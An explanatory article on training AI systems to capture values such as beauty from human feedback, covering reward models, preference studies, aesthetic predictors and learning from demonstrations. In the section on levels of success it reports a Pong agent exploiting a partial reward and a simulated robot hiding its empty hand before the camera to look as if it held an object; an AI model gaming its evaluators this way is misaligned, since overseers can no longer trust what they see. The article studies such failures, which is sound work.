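# Teaching AI systems hard-to-specify values such as beauty through human feedback

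## Why beauty resists a written score

Some things people value, such as a beautiful picture, a graceful movement or a pleasant street, are easy to recognise but hard to define. An engineer who wants an AI system to produce them cannot give it a definition, because nobody has one. Researchers usually collect people's judgements of examples instead and train a system on those. They have done this with paintings, photographs of scenery, simulated robots and real drones.

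Suppose someone asks an AI system for a beautiful picture. If the generator, the part of the system that makes pictures, has learned from a large stock of existing images, it can produce pictures of every quality, so its developers need a way to train it to produce the kind they want. They can supply demonstrations, which are examples of the desired result for it to imitate, or give feedback on the pictures it makes. An annotator, a person whose judgements serve as training data, might pick the better of two pictures (a pairwise comparison), score a picture out of ten, write down what is wrong with it, or fix it by hand.

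Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earned a high score. This score, called the reward, represents how good an outcome is. Learning this way takes far more attempts than any person could mark, so a computer has to do the marking. A programmer can write a formula that turns a picture into a number, or developers can train a reward model, a second model that learns from a modest number of human judgements to predict how people would score or rank pictures they haven't seen. Both are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people value. A formula costs less and anyone can inspect it, so the case for a reward model depends on showing that formulas fail.

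### Three formulas and where they fail

Symmetry is the obvious candidate for a written score of beauty, because people often like it and a computer can measure it, but used alone it would give a blank grey canvas the best possible score. Den Heijer's *Evolving Art using Measures for Symmetry, Compositional Balance and Liveliness* calculates symmetry from the difference in intensity between opposing pixels around one or more axes, and on a blank canvas those pixels do not differ at all. The paper uses symmetry together with the other two measures to evolve images without any human judge.

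A written formula for beauty is hard to get right even for ordinary pictures, because the effect of a feature such as symmetry can depend on the subject. In *Symmetry preference in shapes, faces, flowers and landscapes*, Bertamini et al. (2019) paired 60 greyscale images with perfectly mirror-symmetrical versions and asked 42 people to rate images for beauty, showing each person only one image from any pair. People rated the symmetrical versions of faces and abstract shapes higher than the originals. Symmetry made no detectable difference for flowers, and people preferred the original landscapes. The landscape effect was small, but a formula that always adds points for symmetry will still push landscape scores in the wrong direction. Taste also varies between groups of people. In *Symmetry Is Not a Universal Law of Beauty* (2019), artists and art historians gave their highest beauty ratings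 to simple, asymmetrical images, unlike typical non-experts.

Colour contrast also fails as a measure of beauty. If a formula added up the differences between neighbouring colours, a checkerboard of saturated red and green would score near the top, and every painting that works by restraint would score lower. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) mentions a picture whose "nobly austere" quality comes from its lack of detail and restricted palette. He adds that a colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. His examples come from how critics talk, not from experiments, but one such austere painting is enough to refute a rule that more contrast is always better.

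The share of greenery in a photograph is an unreliable measure of a place's beauty. In *Using deep learning to quantify the beauty of outdoor places*, Seresinhe, Preis and Moat (2017) analysed more than 200,000 photographs of Great Britain that visitors to an online game had rated from 1 (not scenic) to 10 (very scenic). Trees, valleys, coast, castles and viaducts were associated with higher ratings, while grass and athletic fields, though green, were associated with lower ones. The researchers suspect that a picture filled with flat grass lacks anything else worth looking at.

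Combining many measures of beauty predicts people's judgments fairly well if their ratings set the weights, but a model without a fixed list of features does better. Bertamini et al. describe a problem with adding measures together, which psychologists call the "Gestalt nightmare": if someone likes symmetry and likes blue, adding the two preferences may not predict what they will think of a blue symmetrical thing. The scenery data allow a fairly generous test of the additive approach. Seresinhe and colleagues built a model from colour measurements, 102 scene attributes and 205 kinds of outdoor place, and used people's ratings to set the weight of each item. On photographs held back from training, the model's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.544 with the human ranking, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A neural network that worked directly from the images and formed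 its own features reached 0.658. Leaving ties aside, the first model put about 77 of every 100 pairs in the right order, and the neural network about 83.

### Sibley's argument

Sibley's paper is the classic argument that no list of features would be long enough. He distinguishes two kinds of remark about works of art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can confirm that a painting uses pale colours or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Saying that it is delicate, balanced, serene or garish also takes what he calls taste or perceptiveness. He claims that no set of remarks of the first, non-aesthetic kind guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

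Sibley compares aesthetic words with words that do have conditions for their use, from strict to loose. "Square" means having four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but some features, such as being good at chess or grasping instructions quickly, count only towards it, and with enough of them nobody can deny that the person is intelligent. The conditions for a contract are looser still, since offer and acceptance are enough unless something such as fraud or duress voids it. "Delicate" does not fit even this last pattern. A vase may be pale pink, slightly curving, lightly mottled and not at all angular, and one can still sensibly wonder whether it is delicate.

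The features typical of delicacy are almost exactly those typical of insipidity: pale colour, slimness, lightness and a lack of sharp contrast. Sibley observes that a failed picture in the manner of Degas may share more features with a successful one than either shares with a good Fragonard. A score built from such features would therefore give the failed picture and the successful one nearly the same rating.

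He does allow that plain features can rule out an aesthetic quality. A picture made wholly of pale pastels, for example, cannot be garish. But he holds that plain features cannot guarantee an aesthetic quality, except in a few odd cases, such as a description of a face so grim that "hideous" must apply. He argues by collecting cases and asking what a competent speaker would say about them, which is persuasive but not a proof.

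Sibley's argument against formulas does not rule out reward models, even though a trained neural network is itself a formula with a very large number of terms and he insists that the obstacle is not mere complexity. His thesis concerns what would put a judgement beyond question, whereas a reward model only has to guess well. He also holds that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features, down to a particular curve or particular flecks of blue. If so, a learner can pick up on something in the picture even if no one can state it as a rule. He says people learn aesthetic words from "samples and examples, not rules", as when a parent points at roses and autumn leaves, or a critic points at a line, compares one painting with another, tries a metaphor, and repeats the point until the listener sees it.

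The argument still leaves doubt about what the learner has learned. Sibley imagines a man without taste who hides this by working out generalisations from shrewd observation. He frequently says the right thing, but a slight change in the object might ruin his calculations at any time, and Sibley says he "has not seen, but guessed" that the object is delicate. A reward model could be in the same position, and a high rate of correct answers would not reveal it.

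Sibley's subject differs in a second way from the machine learning that came later. He uses "taste" to mean an ability to notice things, and he explicitly sets aside personal liking. An annotator who clicks on the better of two pictures may be reporting either one, and we can't tell which from the click.

### The 2017 backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Most later work builds on this experiment. They cite a long line of earlier studies that applied learning from comparisons to smaller problems. They made the method work with large neural networks, on behaviour much more complicated than anyone had taught that way before.

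A backflip suits the purpose because almost anyone can tell a good one from a bad one, and few people could demonstrate one in the body of a simulated hopping robot. The training ran as a loop:

1. The robot moves about, at first at random, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes clips of one to two seconds from these movements and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
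3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, so that clips people preferred come out with a higher predicted total.
4. The updated predictions go back to the robot, whose new behaviour supplies new clips.

To avoid wasting the person's attention, the system trained several reward models in parallel and asked the person about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this method crude, and in some of their tests it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

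Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. By the end, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the move. It had accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). That is equivalent to 126,000 two-second clips. The 900 pairs that people compared contained at most 1,800 clips, and the reward model scored the rest.

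OpenAI also tried the other route. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and published the result:

reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

The formula gives the robot a higher score for spinning backwards faster, and a higher one still if it does so high up, with its joints working hard and while travelling backwards. It has no term for landing well or looking good. The robot trained on it did flip, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained on human choices.

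This is thin evidence about elegance, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and the published comparison consists of two short animations that no independent viewers judged. The stronger evidence comes from tasks where a true score existed but the researchers hid it from the learner. On eight standard simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought performance close to that of ordinary training with the true score. This shows that the loop can recover a goal from people's choices, but the goals were things like running forward, so it doesn't show that the loop can recover beauty.

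### Acrobatic flight and a formula its own author disagreed with

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a carefully written reward departs from the judgement it is supposed to capture, which the backflip comparison did not. The researchers wanted a quadrotor drone to fly powerloops, which are continuous vertical circles. Their hand-written reward favoured speed along a target circle and penalised jerky commands and straying from the plane of the circle. One person then compared 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and gave usable answers on 1,000 of them. The whole session, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

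Of those 1,000 answers, 76 were ties. On the other 924 pairs, the formula and the annotator picked the same flight 561 times, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The annotator had written the formula, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain their disagreement.

Merk and colleagues conclude that observers judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and that such qualities are hard to express as points awarded moment by moment. This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the case. The system chose some of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, which tends to select close calls. Nobody measured how often the annotator would have given the same answer twice, so part of the gap may be ordinary inconsistency. Another part may reflect an advantage of the formula, which penalises rough control signals that a person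 watching a rendered flight cannot see directly. The evidence suggests that a competent engineer's formula was a poor guide to that engineer's own choices on fairly hard pairs.

The controller trained on the human choices flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone with no further training outside the simulator, as did the one trained on the hand-written reward. Merk and colleagues then taught the drone a vertical figure-eight from human choices alone, with no formula for that manoeuvre. They also report that their method reached 88.4% of the performance of training on the hand-written reward, against 55.2% for a standard method. In those runs, the hand-written reward both supplied the comparisons and scored the results, so the percentages measure how well each method recovered that reward, not how the flights looked to people.

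### Three levels of success

"The system learned what people find beautiful" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that a model can predict people's judgements of new items similar to those it trained on. The scenery network did this for British photographs from a single website. Caltech's *How the Brain Creates Your Taste in Art* describes the same kind of result for paintings, where researchers trained a computer to predict volunteers' taste from data on which paintings they liked. Sibley's man without taste could pass such a test.

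Producing things that people judge good requires more, because training moves a generator towards whatever the reward model scores highly, which may be unlike anything annotators have judged. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the player maximised that part. Over-optimisation is the general name for optimising a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls. The backflip and the figure-eight are successes at this level, according to the people who trained them.

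Faithful generalisation is harder still. It means judging or producing unfamiliar cases in ways that the people who gave the feedback would endorse on reflection. Reflection matters because a person's immediate verdict can be wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The robot had produced something the evaluators judged good, but none of them wanted an empty hand. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

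The same mistake is harder to spot with pictures. Suppose most of the pictures annotators preferred during training happened to be sunsets. A reward model that had learned to detect sunsets would agree with one that had learned something about beauty on nearly every familiar case, and a generator trained on either would produce pictures that people liked. Telling the two models apart requires a conflict case, in which the intended value and the feature that accompanied it lead to opposite choices, such as a dull sunset beside a fine picture of a wet grey street.

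## Choosing whose judgement to learn

Whoever chooses the people who train a reward model decides what the system will learn to rate as beautiful. The choice hardly mattered for the backflip, because almost anyone could have judged it. People disagree far more about paintings and buildings, so a developer has to decide whose ratings to collect and what to do when they conflict.

### How much taste people share

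Psychologists measure how much taste people share by asking them to rate the same things twice. If Anna gives a painting 6 out of 7 both times and Ben gives it 2 both times, they have different tastes. If Anna's score instead drops from 6 to 3 the second time, part of the difference between her and Ben is noise.

The psychologist Hönekopp used repeated ratings of faces in 2006 to divide the variation in people's scores into parts. One part, V(shared), measures how much the faces differ in their average score. Another, V(private), measures how far individuals depart from those averages on particular faces, consistently in both sessions. The private share of taste is then:

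private share = V(private) / (V(private) + V(shared))

Some people also give everything higher marks than others. Hönekopp left this difference out of one version of the index and counted it as private taste in another. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, about half of the stable variation in face ratings was shared, though the figure depended heavily on how varied the faces were.

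The private share is much larger for abstract art than for faces. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women in Vienna rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then repeat the ratings a week later. Among those who rated by their own taste, V(private) was 1.34 and V(shared) was 0.46 for the paintings, a private share of 74%. For faces, V(private) was 0.68 and V(shared) was 1.18, a private share of 36%. Counting generosity as taste raises the shares to 79% and 44%. Most of the women were psychology students, none was an art expert, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the gap between paintings and faces is more reliable than the exact percentages.

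The rest of the women rated what they thought people in general would like. For faces, the two groups' average scores correlated at 0.98, so the change of question barely affected the ranking. For paintings, the correlation was only 0.64. Ratings of art will therefore differ noticeably depending on whether annotators rate what they like or what they think others would like.

People also agree more about nature than about things humans have made. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces, landscapes, the outsides and insides of buildings, and artworks. It measured agreement by comparing each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* lists the scores: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40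 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. People were as consistent with themselves about buildings as about landscapes, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. The pattern also held when people had to press keys rapidly to keep a favourite image on the screen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018).

Vessel suggests that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgements of them have more consequences in daily life, but nobody has established the cause. The network that learned to rank British scenery therefore had a fairly easy subject, since people tend to agree about landscapes. Developers can expect less agreement about photographs of houses, and residents and outsiders may judge the same street differently.

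### The public and its average

The general public are the obvious judges, because they will see most of what the system makes and can supply millions of ratings. Their average rating is also very stable. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* describes beauty ratings of a standard set of images, in which the averages from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, but one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. Averaging cancels out individual tastes, so a reward model could predict the average almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to what any one person likes.

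It can also favour a picture that nobody likes best. Suppose two groups of equal size rate three pictures out of ten:

| | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold photograph | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Sparse drawing | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Bland picture | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A generator that maximises the mean rating will make the bland picture, which is neither group's favourite, as long as the groups are close in size. If group A makes up a fraction *p* of the raters, the bold photograph averages 2 + 7*p*, which exceeds 6 once *p* is above four sevenths, or about 57%. Above that threshold, the generator will always make group A's favourite, and group B, the minority, will get a picture it rates 2.

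Asking for comparisons instead of scores doesn't help when the two groups are the same size. Group A prefers the bold photograph to the bland picture, group B prefers the reverse, and they also disagree on the other two pairs, so all three pictures tie.

Average ratings can also hide disagreement about real photographs. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, found two sets of four images with average beauty ratings between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house clustered around the middle. Ratings of a bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef spread much more widely, with peaks at the low and high ends. An average of 3.5 describes the bull terrier picture badly because people tended to either like or dislike it.

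Whether the bland picture is a mistake depends on its use. For a mural that both groups must walk past, a picture that everyone rates 6 may be fairer than one that half of them rate 9 and the rest rate 2. A picture that someone generates for their own wall needs no such compromise, because the next person can have a different one.

### Critics

Another answer to disagreement is that some people judge better than others. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), looked for "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled". He thought that beauty was a feeling in the viewer, but that some qualities in objects were naturally suited to produce it. His standard was the joint verdict of critics with good sense, fine perception, long practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

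Practice matters most for anyone collecting training data, because the need for it implies that a first reaction can be bad. *Literary Criticism of David Hume* (2017) explains that Hume would answer a bad critic by showing him a principle of art, with examples he can test against his own experience. If the critic still feels nothing, he may at least accept that his taste is lacking. An annotator who clicks through hundreds of pairs isn't shown such principles or examples.

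Professional designers also disagree with one another. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed most about forms, at 72%, and much less about login screens. When asked to explain their choices on the most contested pairs, they differed over whether they preferred calm or dense layouts, whether they preferred light or dark themes, and whether large decorative images helped.

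Some of these were probably close calls. The designers couldn't declare a tie, and they chose "better" rather than "much better" in about three quarters of their answers. Participants also needed only a year of professional experience, which isn't enough to make someone one of Hume's critics. The study is evidence against assuming that professionals share a standard, but it doesn't settle whether a more carefully chosen group would. Peng and colleagues open with the line "each mind perceives a different beauty" and attribute it to Hume, but in his essay it belongs to a sceptical view that he sets out to answer.

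A deeper objection is that practice may teach critics to like what their teachers liked. On this view, taste is socially formed and a critic's verdict reflects a particular education. Nguyen (2026) recalls in *Why We Like Things* that nineteenth-century Britain treated taste as something a government could improve. In 1835 the politician William Ewart argued in Parliament that French manufacturers were outcompeting British ones because the French had better taste. The committee that followed led to public design schools and to museums such as the V&A in London.

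*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* supports part of this view. Genetically related people rated images only slightly more alike than unrelated people did, which suggests that environment is the main influence on which images a person prefers. Genes had more effect on how typical someone's taste was. But "environment" covers everything a person has lived through, so the result doesn't show that schools or social class in particular are responsible.

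In *How our sense of beauty takes shape in the brain*, Vantansever, Stamatakis and Liang report that art expertise was associated with differences in how strongly the brains of 34 volunteers encoded their responses to Chinese paintings. They take this as a sign that training changes how people experience beauty. Another possible explanation is that people who already respond strongly to pictures are more likely to take up art.

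If taste is learned, neither critics nor the public are neutral judges. Critics have noticed more, which is a good reason to consult them, but they have also learned particular preferences, such as the art historians' liking for asymmetry. Choosing critics as judges therefore makes the standard more careful but also changes it.

### One deliberate taste

A studio can train a model on a single definite taste instead of averaging many. The image-generation company Krea did this in 2025 with FLUX.1 Krea, a model it developed with Black Forest Labs. The team wanted to avoid the "AI look" of shiny surfaces, waxy skin and blurred backgrounds.

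The team argued that if one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, either person's choices would be enough to train a model that excels at that style, but the merged choices would favour neither style strongly enough to please either person. It limited this argument to matters of taste. Where there is a right answer, as with legible lettering or the number of fingers on a hand, it thought that more data from more people helps.

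*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the Krea team's findings, adds that mixed preferences pushed the model towards simple symmetrical compositions. It also reports that fewer than a million carefully chosen images were enough for strong gains in the later stages of training. A small team can choose that many images, but not billions, so training on a single taste becomes practical.

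Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open models and matched a closed one, FLUX1.1 [pro], in tests of human preference. So a model with a specific taste can still be popular. But the announcement does not compare FLUX.1 Krea with the same model trained on pooled preferences, so its success could come from better images or better training rather than from its specific taste.

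Krea has since moved towards offering many styles. *Krea 2 Technical Report* describes the aim of letting users explore different looks instead of receiving "a single polished default". But the company still collects all its human preference data in house, from staff who know the model's quirks.

### Separate models for separate people

Developers can also give each person their own reward model. Peng and colleagues trained models on individual designers' choices, with 360 training pairs per designer. These models predicted their own designer's choices better than a model trained on all 20 designers' choices, even though that model had 20 times as much data. This suggests that adding other people's preferences to the training data can make a model worse at predicting one person's.

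Few users will judge 360 pairs before asking for a picture. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) tried to learn a user's taste from far fewer judgements. They gathered about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images, with 15 people rating each image, and trained a reward model that stores a set of numbers representing each rater's taste. A new user rates a small set of images, and the system finds earlier raters who liked similar images and blends their numbers into a profile for that user. It also uses facts such as age and nationality.

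For 27 people absent from the training data, the model was 66.3% accurate at predicting which of two images a person had rated higher. HPSv3, a general reward model that uses no information about the individual, was 64.3% accurate. The gain is small, and personalisation may not account for all of it, because HPSv3 had not trained on this dataset. Better evidence comes from a user study, in which people preferred images optimised for them to images optimised for somebody else. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a different method, in which a model infers a user's criteria from their past choices and judges new images by those criteria.

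Personal models can also help when a group has to share one result. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), 21 people each taught a system what "respectful" behaviour meant for an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards. Their definitions varied widely. Blair and colleagues argue that pooling feedback at the start hides such differences and can suppress minority views. If developers model each person separately first, the disagreement stays visible and someone can decide openly how to combine the results.

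### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, one of the most widely used measures of image beauty, was trained on the judgements of people who were mostly hobby photographers and AI enthusiasts. It is a small model that scores any image from roughly 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built it in 2022. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures the predictor had selected, and researchers still use the scores to compare generators. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces where the predictor's standard of beauty came from and tests which kinds of images it scores highly.

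About 60% of the 428,632 training images came from an English-language photography contest site, where members voted on them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% came from a collection that 18 volunteers rated. Images in the two smaller collections typically had one rating each.

Each contest photograph had about 210 votes, but voters judged how well it suited a theme such as skyscapes, and Schuhmann's model learned only the average vote. The researchers who first published the votes had kept the full distribution of votes for each photograph, because the photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

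Schuhmann chose the model's design and data mix by looking at the results and following what he called his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues conclude that he built the predictor to suit one man's taste. That seems too strong, since hundreds of strangers supplied the ratings, but he did choose whose ratings to use. The Krea team also relied on its own taste, but it said openly that this was the purpose of its model. Other developers adopted Schuhmann's predictor as a general measure of quality.

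Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. The table shows some of their results.

| Collection | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Metropolitan Museum departments** | | |
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 8% |
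| Asian Art | 4.93 | 4% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0.02% |
| **WikiArt styles** | | |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 38% |
| Realism | 5.87 | 39% |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 9% |
| Pop Art | 5.05 | 2% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 0.3% |

Only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5, a common cut-off for "high quality". They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman collections. On WikiArt, 208 of the 214 street scenes and other works by Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762.

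Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in the museum scores, meaning that the predictor judges the world's art by white, Western taste. The table fits a narrower explanation at least as well, which is that the predictor scores objects low because it learned from photographs and other flat pictures. European sculpture and decorative art scored almost the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scored lowest of all. These departments all hold mainly objects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this may be part of the explanation. The harm to a generator's training data is much the same either way, because a filter that discards pictures of objects will discard most of what some cultures made.

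The filter also affects which people appear in the data. Taylor and colleagues took about 1.2 billion captioned web images that had scored at least 4.5 and looked at which captions survived a cut-off of 6.5. Captions that mentioned women survived more often than chance would predict, while those that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims survived less often. The surviving set had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women" and none with "non-binary". Captions do not reliably describe who is in a picture, but generators use them to learn how words relate to images.

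The predictor may also no longer measure what people like. On pairs of Maerten and colleagues' AI-generated images, it picked the one a person had rated higher in 51.1% of cases, barely better than a coin flip. It did no better at predicting the average rating.

### Descriptive measures and a default

Taylor and colleagues argue that any single number for beauty will be deeply flawed, and ask developers to use measures that describe an image without ranking it. A developer could then say that a generator favours photorealism, or a particular visual culture, and artists could choose a generator that suited them. The contest photographs already had such labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Companies may resist, since admitting that different models suit different purposes makes it harder to call one of them the best.

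Descriptive labels need checking too. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the LAION predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism, but it scored Impressionist paintings as highly as Realist ones and ranked dozens of woodblock prints among the museum's best. Their results would better fit the label "recognisable scenes in flat pictures".

Someone who types "a cat on a chair" has not chosen a style, and will not want to rate a set of pictures before getting one. The generator must still produce something, so it will have a default style whether or not its developers chose one. A common standard is also a reasonable starting point where people largely agree. HPSv3 came within two percentage points of the personalised model without using any information about the person.

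A default can do less damage if developers use it only to remove failures. Lee and colleagues use aesthetic scores to drop images of extremely poor quality from Krea 2's training data, but never to give high-scoring images extra weight. This still takes some judgement about taste because, as they point out, a scorer may mark down a deliberately blurred photograph. But a low cut-off leaves far more styles in the data than a cut-off of 6.5, and users who want something other than the default can still ask for it.

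## Teaching by demonstration

The most direct way to convey a taste is to show examples of it, such as admired photographs, passages by a good novelist or recordings of a skilled musician. A developer can train a system to imitate the examples, or to infer what their makers wanted and pursue the same goals.

### Imitating the examples

When developers train a language model or an image generator to imitate examples, they call it supervised fine-tuning. To get stories in the manner of one novelist, a developer might:

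1. take a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text;
2. cut the novelist's books into short passages and describe what happens in each;
3. give the model a description and have it predict the passage word by word;
4. adjust the model so that the novelist's actual words become more probable, and repeat with the other passages.

The developer can then describe a new scene, and the model will write it in something like the novelist's voice.

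Behavioural cloning does the same with actions. A recording of someone playing a video game pairs each image on the screen with the keys the player pressed at that moment, and the system learns to predict the keys from the image. Training measures only how well the system matches the player, so the player's mistakes count as right answers.

A cloned player also tends to drift away from what the human did. One small error may take it somewhere the human never went, such as the bottom of a pond. It has no example to follow there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong.

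### Inferring the aim

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual process backwards, starting with behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it:

1. Record what people do.
2. Assume something about how their actions relate to what they want. Many methods assume that people are "noisily rational", which means that they usually choose well but sometimes slip.
3. Search for the reward that would make the recorded actions most probable.
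4. Train a system to maximise that reward.

The usual version of the noisy-rationality assumption is:

probability of a choice = exp(value of that choice) / sum of exp(value) over all available choices

If one option is worth 2 and the only other is worth 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time.

Inferring what a person wants takes more work than imitating what they do, but the result can be more useful. A system that copied a gardener's planting in a damp climate would put the same ferns in a dry one, where they would die. If it had inferred that the gardener wanted shade and soft textures, it could choose other plants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) says that learning a reward is often better than imitating in new environments, in tasks where the system must outperform people, and in tasks where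 people need to understand what it is aiming for.

### What ten courtyards leave open

Suppose an architect collects photographs of ten courtyards she admires. All are enclosed, old, planted and photographed in sunlight. She might care about any one of these features or any combination, and the photographs fit all 15 possibilities equally well. A hundred more photographs of the same kind would not eliminate any of them, but one photograph of a recently built courtyard she admires would eliminate the eight that require age.

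The collection also has no courtyards that she dislikes, because people who gather examples of what they admire leave those out. A courtyard that was enclosed, old, planted and sunlit but that she still found gloomy would show that she cares about something else too.

A system that imitates the photographs will probably reproduce all four features together, without having to decide which explanation is right. This may satisfy the architect until she asks for a courtyard at night. A system that infers a reward has to choose one of the explanations, and watching more of what people do may never show which one is correct.

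### Goals and mistakes

An amateur painter who always paints figures with their hands in their pockets may like the pose, or she may be unable to paint hands. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot show whether a person's choices reflect preferences or limitations, even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

They divide a person into a reward *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and lack of skill. Behaviour is the result of applying the planner to the reward, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The painter's pictures are therefore compatible with absurd explanations as well as sensible ones:

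- She wants to make exactly the brushstrokes she makes, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly those brushstrokes, and always does the worst thing by her own standards.
- She wants nothing at all, and paints this way regardless.

When many explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three absurd ones contain very little else, so they are among the simplest by this measure.

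Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Define a reversed planner, −*p*, which does with any reward what *p* would do with the negative of that reward. Then:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A person who wants the opposite and plans in reverse behaves identically, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them hardly lengthens the program.

A system that guesses wrong could do great harm. Whatever the system does, some reward will fit everything it has seen and make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is much longer than the absurd ones. They support this with examples of how complicated human biases are, but do not prove it. The result about opposite goals does not depend on that conjecture, although it assumes a reasonable programming language.

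Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what people want from what they do. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Assuming that people rarely do the opposite of what they want, for example, would already rule out the possibility that a painter always does her worst.

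Other kinds of feedback can narrow the choice further. Someone could show the painter two portraits, one with well-painted hands and one with hands in pockets, and ask which she prefers. Choosing takes no skill with a brush, so her answer is better evidence of her taste than her own pictures are. But interpreting her choice also takes an assumption about how she behaves. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to pick the clip with the higher reward, and that they answer at random 10% of the time. The theorem rules out learning what people want without any assumptions about them. Practical methods all make some, and few people would object to these, so the theorem is a much smaller obstacle in practice than it first appears.

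### Waterfalls and village houses

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested what AI agents could learn from human examples and feedback in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape and build with blocks. The organisers' proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), explains that they chose tasks without a reward function and let teams use any type of human feedback.

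The four tasks were finding a cave, making a waterfall, penning animals and building a house. The agent had to make a "beautiful" waterfall, then move to a good spot and take "a scenic picture" of it. The house had to match the style of the surrounding village without copying another house exactly. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task. People then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and said which had done better. A rating system similar to those used in chess turned their answers into scores.

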